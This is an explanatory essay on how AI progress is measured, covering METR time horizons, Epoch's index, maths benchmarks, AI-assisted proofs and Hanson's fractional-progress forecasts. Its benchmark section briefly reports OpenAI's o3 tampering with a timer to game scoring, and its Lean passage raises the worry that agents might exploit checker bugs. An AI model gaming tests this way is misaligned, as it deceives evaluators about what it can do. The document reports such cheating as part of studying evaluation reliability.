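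Epoch set the scale's units arbitrarily by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. On a hypothetical benchmark with a = 0.1, ten extra points would raise a model's score from 50% to 73%, but the scale does not measure how much of the distance to human ability a model has covered.

In Epoch's tables, GPT-4 scores 125.8 points in March 2023, o1 142.3 in December 2024 and Astra 167 in September 2026. The best score rose by 16.5 points in the first 21 months and by almost 25 in the next 21. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to about April 2024 and estimates that growth has been around 90% faster since then, at some 15 points a year. Epoch's data up to September 2026 show growth of 14 points a year. On these figures, progress sped up once, around the time reasoning models arrived, and has been steady since.

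A study of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, suggests a second acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz relays its main conclusion, that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI.) The two findings differ largely because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could argue for otherwise steady progress with a single jump, Claude Mythos in spring 2026. Anthropic redacted parts of the study, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge.

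### METR's time horizon

METR's own measure, the 50% time horizon, has more intuitive units. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. It measures how difficult the tasks are, and a model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

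P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and β says how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is exactly one half.

The horizon is much shorter if the work has to be reliable. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's first results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Putting both numbers into the formula gives a β of about 0.8. The same curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at around half a minute, though this is a long extrapolation. METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one. It also found that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the ratio between them has stayed roughly the same.

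A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the model's chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
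| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from a table METR published in January 2026, before it corrected a mistake that had inflated recent values by up to 20%. GPT-5's horizon is over an hour longer here than in the earlier report because METR had enlarged its set of tasks and changed its software. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models in this way, and the new values mostly lay within the old margins of error. This is reassuring about the method, but it also shows that those margins were wide.

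Estimates of the growth rate depend heavily on the starting date. METR originally found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 131 days counting from 2023 and 89 days counting from 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of a little over four months for the 80% horizon. These differences matter for extrapolation because a horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold.

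Even METR's staff have underestimated the pace. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed roughly 40 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March, after Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours, she thought this guess was much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

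The interval is wide because METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had only guessed how long a person would need. Once a model succeeds at nearly every task in the set, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the longest tasks, where there are no results to constrain it. METR therefore calls measurements above 16 hours with that set unreliable.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. If this is right, the trend has continued at about the pace of the previous two years.

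### FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch commissioned from specialists. Each has a definite answer, such as a large number, so a computer can mark it and guessing rarely works. The problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, might take a researcher weeks. When Epoch introduced the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and later solved the one problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

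The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected edition, with 43 problems in Tier 4, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In 2025, a model that correctly answered a faulty problem might have got no credit. But if Tier 4 had about the average share of errors, corrections could account for at most about 40 points of the rise. OpenAI funded the benchmark and can see many of its problems, though Epoch withholds some as a check.

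Humanity's Last Exam covers far more subjects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released it in January 2025, with some 2,500 questions by nearly a thousand specialists in fields from classics to chemistry. The organisers kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, which partly explains the low early scores. OpenAI's o1 got about 9%. Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and Anthropic reported about 57% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, both without tools.

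A perfect score on Humanity's Last Exam would be a bad sign, because some of the official answers are probably wrong. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research laboratory, estimated that published research contradicts about 29% of the official answers to the chemistry and biology questions. The organisers did their own review and put the share of doubtful answers at around 18%.

### Research mathematics

Open problems have no answer key that could leak, but early claims that AI had solved them were weak. In November 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found overlooked solutions on the web, according to Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025). Ten days later the company Harmonic said that its system had proved another of Erdős's conjectures. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects these problems, pointed out that the system had solved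 the easier of two versions.

The results of autumn 2026 go far beyond earlier ones. On 8 September, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI's proof shows that it can. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

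Two weeks later, mathematicians believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from its 166 dense pages, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). People were also already close to a solution. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been making progress on a related problem, and OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours about their work. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November the pair announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

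On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. Outsiders have since worked through a small part of the 722. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists about a dozen independent formalisations and extensions, including a direct Lean proof by Alex Kontorovich of a result about the Riemann zeta function.

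The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, extended to nearly all complex numbers s, and its zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its zeros, apart from some well-understood exceptions, have a real part of 1/2. One of OpenAI's October results ruled out zeros with a real part above 7/8, already far more than anyone had proved before.

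Claude had failed to prove the full hypothesis that summer. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, published on 10 August 2026, reported only an improved lower bound on the share of zeros that lie on the line. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the hypothesis no closer to a solution. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof that he had developed with an internal version of Claude in about six weeks. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper.

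Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that such claims appear every year and almost all are wrong. This one passed its checks within a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis exactly as experts had already written it in Mathlib, rather than an easier problem under the same name. Several proof checkers written by different programmers then accepted the proof.

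Those checkers mattered because AI models had recently found bugs in Lean, and some people wondered whether an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. He had just written a checker that is formally proved never to accept a false proof, and it accepted Alpöge's. *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. These checks leave little doubt that the proof is correct.

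People have been slower to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic and colleagues, again with Claude, released a shorter version of 76,000 lines, which also passed independent checks, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo explained the core argument in 15 steps. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page account for human readers, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026).

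The Clay Institute had not decided by then whether to award its prize. Its rules require publication, two years of scrutiny and general acceptance. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president as saying the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era".

Nobody outside Anthropic has checked how the discovery came about. Alpöge says he steered Claude toward a promising approach, and that Claude then outpaced him, making advances that went beyond his grasp of some of the mathematics. This would be a major achievement for any research assistant, but it is weaker evidence about what Claude could do without an expert number theorist choosing the direction. Outsiders cannot repeat the work with the same model, and Anthropic has not said how many other problems Claude attempted without success.

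Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, has a good reply to the worry about selective reporting. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him pointing out that, for decades beforehand, people had named a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

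### Leaks, faulty tests and cheating

Most measurements of AI are much less reliable than a proof checked in Lean, partly because test questions often leak into the training text, as may have happened with GPT-3. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new primary-school arithmetic problems to match a popular benchmark. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, but the leading models' scores hardly dropped. Leaks therefore inflated some models' scores but did not explain the general rise.

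Faulty tests can hide ability as well. In 2024 OpenAI had programmers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and discarded about two thirds, mostly because the description was vague or the tests could reject a good solution. The cleaned-up benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of these that models often failed and found that at least 59.4%, or about 82 tasks, still had tests that reject correct solutions, The Decoder reported. Those tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a score far above 84% might partly reflect memorized solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. OpenAI now considers the benchmark useless as a measure of coding ability, and in September Epoch rated it "Flawed".

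Models can also raise their scores by cheating. In 2025 METR found that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring in about 30% of its runs on one set of machine-learning tasks, for instance by tampering with the timer when the task was to make a program faster. METR now searches for such runs with software and by hand, and people decide whether to change the score. The harness, which is the software around the model, can affect scores just as much. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 62.7% with another.

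Better tests could fix most of these problems, but researchers mostly measure performance on tasks a computer can mark, and that is harder to fix. Developers train on the same kind of task, so scores may rise faster than ability at other tasks. METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge their output as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

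The November update therefore included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and METR's employees are not neutral about what makes a good evaluation. Still, it is striking that systems that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis failed completely at a routine part of METR's work.

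Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the growth rate is misleading too. It cites figures from inside OpenAI, where the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Four months at one company is a short record, and staff may hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would hold the success rate down. By contrast, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which covered areas such as self-driving and computer use, found similar exponential trends outside software, though from very different starting levels and with less robust data. Those tests also had scoring rules, so they cannot settle whether messy work follows the same trend.

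Yudkowsky thinks it is not very reassuring that progress is limited to testable tasks, because a company can also test whether AI is getting better at making AI. He is partly right. A developer can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's loss or raises its scores, but choosing which line of research to pursue is harder to test because the results may take months.

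## Can progress be stated as a fraction of the way to human level?

Epoch's index measures how fast models have improved, but not how much of the distance to human ability remains. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, tried to estimate this in 2012. He asked people with twenty years' experience in one subfield of AI what fraction of the way to human level it had covered in that time, a measure known as fractional progress.

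### Hanson's survey

Hanson wrote *AI Progress Estimate* after a conference on reasoning under uncertainty, a branch of AI he had worked in two decades earlier. The demonstration that impressed him most was of a system that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of the sentences as true and 7.9% as describing something important in the video. He called these results "actually pretty impressive" given the difficulty of the task.

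He guessed that his own area had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human level in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration, and a few veterans at the conference roughly agreed. By 2017 he had asked 14 other people, mostly at conferences and private meetings, and eight of them also said 5% or 10%. He asked them to judge each field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, so that they couldn't redefine it in hindsight as whatever had gone well.

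To turn an answer into a forecast, Hanson assumed that the pace would stay the same:

remaining years = N/f − N

If a field covers a fraction f of the way to human level in N years, the whole distance takes N/f years at that average pace, leaving N/f − N years to go. A field that covered 10% in 20 years would need 200 years in total, so 180 would remain. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was at least a century away at current rates, and maybe a great many centuries.

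The formula is very sensitive when the fraction is small. An answer of 5% instead of 10% raises the estimated wait from 180 years to 380, and it is hard to believe that anyone asked in casual conversation at a conference can tell 5% from 10%.

### The 2016 survey

AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a similar question in 2016. Respondents gave their area and how long they had worked in it. They then compared where the area stood when they started, where it stood at the time of the survey, and where it would have to be for software to do the tasks it studies at roughly human level. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) applied Hanson's formula to both surveys and counted the remaining years from 2020. It used 107 of the 111 answers from 2016, leaving out those about fields that had already reached human level.

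| Respondents | Number | Median years from 2020 | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | about 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, all usable answers | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the field | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 | 2044 |

Much of the gap between the two surveys comes from respondents' experience, since Hanson asked only veterans. The gap is also smaller than it looks. An answer of about 12% from someone with exactly twenty years in a field would produce the 2016 veterans' median of 142 years, and 12% is not far above Hanson's usual range. For someone with five years in a field, an answer of about 15% would produce the newcomers' median.

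So newcomers may have thought AI had progressed about as far since 2011 as veterans thought it had since 1996. Both groups could be right if most of the progress came after 2011, which is plausible because AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012. But newcomers may also overrate the work they have seen firsthand. AI Impacts offers both explanations, and eight veterans are too few to decide between them.

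In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their field was accelerating. Of the nine Hanson respondents who addressed the point, four (44%) said the same, three saw a steady pace and two saw a slowdown. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014, updated until 2020) dates all three reports of a steady pace to 2012 and all four reports of acceleration to 2014 to 2016. Henry Kautz, on language, and Jeff Legault, on robotics, both placed the acceleration in the previous five years.

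### If the pace changes

Suppose a field has covered 10% of the distance and now moves at 0.5% a year, but its pace doubles every five years. It then needs about 23 years to finish instead of 180. If the pace starts at r and doubles every d years, the distance covered after T years is

r × (d / ln 2) × (2^(T/d) − 1)

and setting this equal to 90% gives the answer. A pace that doubles only every ten years gives about 38 years, and one that doubles every twenty gives 57. With a five-year doubling, it hardly matters whether the field has covered 5% or 10% so far, because the wait is 29 years in the first case and 23 in the second. The forecast depends much more on whether the pace changes than on the number Hanson asked for.

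One reason to expect the pace of progress to change is that it may have depended on rapid growth in computation. The computation available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the twenty years before Hanson's survey, so the "constant" pace his respondents remembered may have needed exponential growth to sustain it. Another 372 years of that growth would multiply computation by 1,000^18.6, or about 10^56. All the sunlight that has ever reached Earth could not power that much computation on ordinary computers, and evolution produced human intelligence with far less. It seems more likely that either the pace would rise as computation grew, or computation would stop growing and the old pace would no longer be a guide.

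This is a strong objection to Hanson's 372-year estimate, but it doesn't show that human-level AI is near. If the missing piece is an idea, more computation may not supply it. People who believe this can still reject the estimate, since they have no particular reason to expect ideas to arrive at a constant rate either.

Recent forecasting errors also suggest that people find fast progress hard to anticipate. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These errors do not prove that the pace kept rising, because fast but steady progress would also exceed low forecasts. Epoch's index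 shows one acceleration around 2024 and little change in speed since. The evidence therefore counts against assuming that the pace of 1992 to 2012 still holds, without establishing that progress doubles every five years.

### What does 10% mean?

Hanson's formula works only if every percentage point is about equally hard to cover. For example, $1,000 growing by 10% a year takes 48 years to reach $100,000, which is about a tenth of the way to $1 million. The formula then predicts a wait of more than 400 years for the rest, but the real wait is 24 years. On a scale where each tenfold increase counts equally, $100,000 is two thirds of the way, and the formula gives the right answer. Nobody knows whether a researcher who says "10%" is thinking of something like dollars or something like tenfold steps.

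Holden Karnofsky, who has funded research on AI forecasting, doubts that a suitable scale exists. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, he compares AI with a child. If we didn't already know how people grow up, watching someone from birth to age eight wouldn't tell us that they were a third of the way to being able to start a business or make an important scientific discovery. AI also acquires abilities in a different order from people. For example, it mastered chess long before it could reliably tell dogs from cats. Karnofsky reports that some researchers he knows call a new result huge while others call it minor. Percentage scores for AGI replace such impressions with tests, but their designers still have to decide how much each ability counts.

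Hanson's respondents disagreed in this way. Boi Faltings and Henry Kautz said that constraint satisfaction, or finding a solution that obeys a set of rules (a school timetable, for example), had passed human level twenty years earlier. Francesca Rossi, an expert in the neighbouring field of constraint reasoning, said 10%. On language, Claire Cardie said 20% in 2013, but Kautz said 10% in 2016, after three more years of progress. They may have had different problems in mind, but if so, it is unclear what the median of their answers describes.

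The estimated fraction can also fall as research advances. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that each success, from image recognition to the bar exam, expands people's idea of what human-level AI involves. If a researcher solves 20 problems out of a supposed 100 and then discovers that there were really 400, the estimate falls from 20% to 5%. Hanson's rule about judging fields as people once conceived them guards against redefining the field, but the estimate can still fall if the original problem turns out to be harder than it looked.

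Even if the percentages were exact, the forecast would depend on which fields need to reach human level. AI Impacts assumed that AI as a whole reaches it when the median subfield does, but noted that AGI might arrive with only a few subfields at human level, or might require subfields that don't exist yet. This choice can move the date by thousands of years. By Faltings's account, constraint satisfaction had already reached human level by the 1990s. Thore Husfeldt said in 2017 that work on explanations that humans can understand had covered less than 0.5% of the distance in twenty years. At that rate, it would reach human level in about the year 6000 or later.

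The calculation also treats subfields as if they advanced separately. This was reasonable before GPT-3, but one improved model can now raise performance in many subfields at once, including some that had barely progressed in decades. Slow past progress in a subfield is therefore weak evidence about its future, because the method that transforms it may come from elsewhere.

The 2016 answers hint that people did not think carefully about how the parts relate to the whole. Respondents who named machine learning or deep learning as their field implied a median of 32 years, compared with 44 for those who named something narrower, such as robotics. If the whole includes the parts, it should not arrive twelve years before the typical part. (The two groups as published have 69 and 70 members, more than the 107 answers in total, so the exact medians deserve some suspicion.)

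### Hanson's subfields in 2026

Assuming a constant pace, each answer implies how far the field should have come by 2026 from the same starting point. The table shows the results for the fields where a comparison is possible.

| Subfield | Respondent and year | Covered in 20 years | Expected by 2026 | Human level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 33% | 2093 |
| Language | Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 15% | 2196 |
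| Reasoning under uncertainty | Hanson and colleagues, 2012 | 5–10% | 8.5–17% | 2192–2392 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 17% | 2192 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 8.5% | 2392 |
| Robotics | Legault, 2016 | 5% | 7.5% | 2396 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | under 2% | after 3990 |
| Human-understandable explanation | Husfeldt, 2017 | under 0.5% | under 1% | about 6000 or later |

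The forecast for language was badly wrong. Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, told Hanson in 2014 that translation and speech recognition had become usable but that deeper question answering still had far to go. By 2026 general models translate, answer difficult questions and write working software from a description. It's hard to defend the claim that AI has covered only a third of the distance from the programs of 1993 to human level, let alone 15%, although it's debatable whether these models understand language as people do.

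Hanson's own area is harder to score. His 2012 paper was about prediction markets, which combine many people's forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard forecasting questions, with general models about six months behind. He lists conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, among the remaining challenges. These results make 17% look much too low, but they do not show that the whole subfield has reached human level, because forecasting is only one use of reasoning under uncertainty.

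How much progress knowledge representation has made depends on how the field's goal is defined. Its researchers looked for ways to write down what people know, including common sense, in a form that a program could reason with. Language models mostly skip that step and learn from text. On SimpleBench, a test with questions such as how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan after three minutes, advanced high-school students get about 75%. OpenAI's o1 got roughly half that, but *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) reports the first models to basically reach human level. On this evidence, the field has advanced a long way if its goal was a machine with common sense, although one short test covers little of what people know. But if the goal was to write the knowledge down explicitly, language models have overtaken that approach.

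Mitchell's field, analogical reasoning, has no agreed test of human level. The closest available result is Astra's on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, where a system has to work out unfamiliar rules. Even the lower of Astra's two scores, 62.7%, is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 8.5% of the distance to human level, though the puzzles may capture only part of what Mitchell meant.

Chatbots fluently explain school mathematics or a legal clause to anyone who asks, but mathematicians found the AI proofs of autumn 2026 hard to understand. Husfeldt's pessimism about explanation seems more justified at the frontier of research than in everyday use.

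The robotics answers have held up best, since home robots such as 1X's NEO still need human operators for some of their work. Even so, Dollar's figure of less than 1% may be too low, and he had noticed progress accelerating when he gave it.

The assumption of a constant pace was least accurate in fields that language models could enter and most accurate where machines have to handle objects. Hanson's survey is therefore a better guide for someone who defines human-level AI to include physical work than for someone who counts only cognitive tasks.

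### Hanson's defence of the outside view

Hanson's method uses the outside view, forecasting from the record of similar cases without relying on a theory of how the thing works. He defended it in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, when he still thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several.

Hanson gives a psychological reason for asking about fractions. When people think about something distant and abstract, they tend to trust simple theories and forget messy details, so they may be confident of a happy marriage some day but unsure whether their current relationship will last the week. Similarly, a researcher asked when AI will match humans answers from a general impression, but if she is asked to describe twenty years in one field, she remembers the problems nobody solved. Hanson also distrusts direct forecasts because people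 give very different dates for nearly equivalent milestones. Karnofsky cites a gap of almost 80 years in one survey.

The 2016 survey is some evidence against Hanson's view. Researchers gave both a date and a fraction, and the median date was 2056 whether stated directly or implied by the fractions. If the direct question made people forget the difficulties, the question about fractions should have produced later dates, but it did so only for people with long experience. Hanson would say we should trust these people because they can list the simplifying assumptions that made a success like AlphaGo possible. That is a fair point about individual demonstrations, but long experience with the methods that deep learning replaced may be a poor guide to deep learning.

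He also argues that innovation mostly consists of many small improvements. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly, and even highly cited papers account for a small share of all citations. He thinks intelligence is similar, a large collection of tools that are each only partly general. If so, progress expected to take two centuries might take 10% more or less time, but it won't suddenly finish next year. He granted that AlphaGo was a jump, but considered it no larger than earlier jumps in seventy years of computing.

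Hanson said that examples of single innovations with a big effect on performance could change his view. The transformer, trained at large scale, is an obvious candidate. A defender of his view could answer that it needed better chips, more text and thousands of engineering improvements, and that developers still train models on many particular kinds of task. This may well be right about how innovation works, but it doesn't show that the pace of progress is constant, since many small improvements can also arrive faster than before.

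Human evolution raises a similar difficulty. Hanson holds that human brains have much the same architecture as chimpanzee brains, and that modest improvements crossed a threshold that let people accumulate culture. He takes this as evidence against a single secret of intelligence. It also implies that a small change in the brain can greatly change what a species achieves. Someone who judged progress by achievements just before the threshold would then have greatly overestimated the distance left.

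Other outside views don't need an estimate of the fraction completed. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, from Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) and reviewed by Hanson, treats each year of AI research, each year of a researcher's work or each increase in computation as a trial that could have produced AGI but did not. Its central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, with plausible assumptions giving anything from 1% to 18%. This approach still requires a decision about what counts as a trial. A decade of rapid growth in computation contains far more trials if they are defined by increases in computation than if they are defined by calendar years.

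Hanson cautioned that his method relies on past experience that stops being relevant if a field's regime changes, meaning its kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives. The tools of language research certainly changed after 2012, and so did the incentives once companies could sell one model for hundreds of uses. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote predicting that AI will affect the world much as earlier technologies did, makes a similar exception for a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement.

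The same condition applies to forecasts based on the fast years. Someone who thinks AI has covered half the distance to human level since 2020 can put six years and 50% into Hanson's formula and get human-level AI in 2032. That forecast also assumes the pace will hold, the second half is no harder than the first, and everyone means the same thing by "halfway".

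## How general are recent systems when tested against definitions of general intelligence?

In Hanson's surveys, researchers decided for themselves what "human level" meant. Several groups have since tried to define it with tests that others can check. Their results range from 24% for GPT-5 to 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The gap comes partly from progress between those two models and partly from disagreement about what makes an intelligence general.

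### Ten abilities of an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published with 32 co-authors in October 2025, takes its list of abilities from research on human intelligence. For over a century, psychologists have given people mental tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people do well. For example, people who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on tests of factual knowledge, so the two probably draw on a common ability. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory sorts these groups into broad abilities, and most modern intelligence tests follow it.

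Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten abilities for AI and made each worth 10% of the total score. A system that scores 100% is an AGI by their definition. Examiners grade the answers by hand and can substitute new questions, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the exam.

| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
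| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, probability and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
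| Vision | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Transcribe a talk; say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read, write and calculate quickly; draw circles with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The paper calls this a jagged profile. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. It could use information from the current conversation but couldn't reliably remember earlier ones. People work around this by giving the model long documents to reread each time or connecting it to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues think such workarounds create an illusion of generality, because they are expensive and fail on work that needs weeks of accumulated experience.

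The website for *A Definition of AGI* lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the most recent result is GPT-5's 57%, for a model from August 2025. The breakdown still gives some idea of how later progress would affect the score. Of the 43 points GPT-5 missed, 39 were for memory, perception and speed. Perfect reasoning would have added three points, and further progress in mathematics, even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, would have added none because GPT-5 already had full marks there.

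This is reasonable for a measure of breadth, but it depends on having the right list, and the list is based on differences between people. If nearly everyone has an ability to the same degree, such as the ability to pick up a first language, the statistics won't detect it. AI may be weakest at these abilities. Other researchers have also chosen different lists. The ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in March 2026 include attention and social cognition, according to Fortune (2026). Neither has its own heading in the Hendrycks list, where understanding other people's beliefs is worth two points under reasoning.

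### Can strengths make up for weaknesses?

In a simple average, ten points for mathematics are as good as ten for memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this lets a system look general while it fails completely at something essential. He proposes a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n abilities, each from 0 to 1. With p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. With p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean. The lower p is, the more the weakest abilities lower the result.

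Suppose a system scores 90% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 81%, but its geometric mean is 0%, because a geometric mean is calculated by multiplying the scores together. The table compares this system with a slightly better one and with GPT-5.

| Profile | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine abilities at 90%, one at 0% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| Nine abilities at 90%, one at 10% | 82% | 72% | 50% |
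| GPT-5 as published | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with memory storage raised to 30% | 60% | 54% | 49% |

A small gain in a system's weakest ability barely changes the arithmetic mean of its scores but can greatly raise the geometric and harmonic means. Fourati therefore averages the generalized mean M_p over all values of p from −1 (harmonic) to 1 (arithmetic), and gets 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

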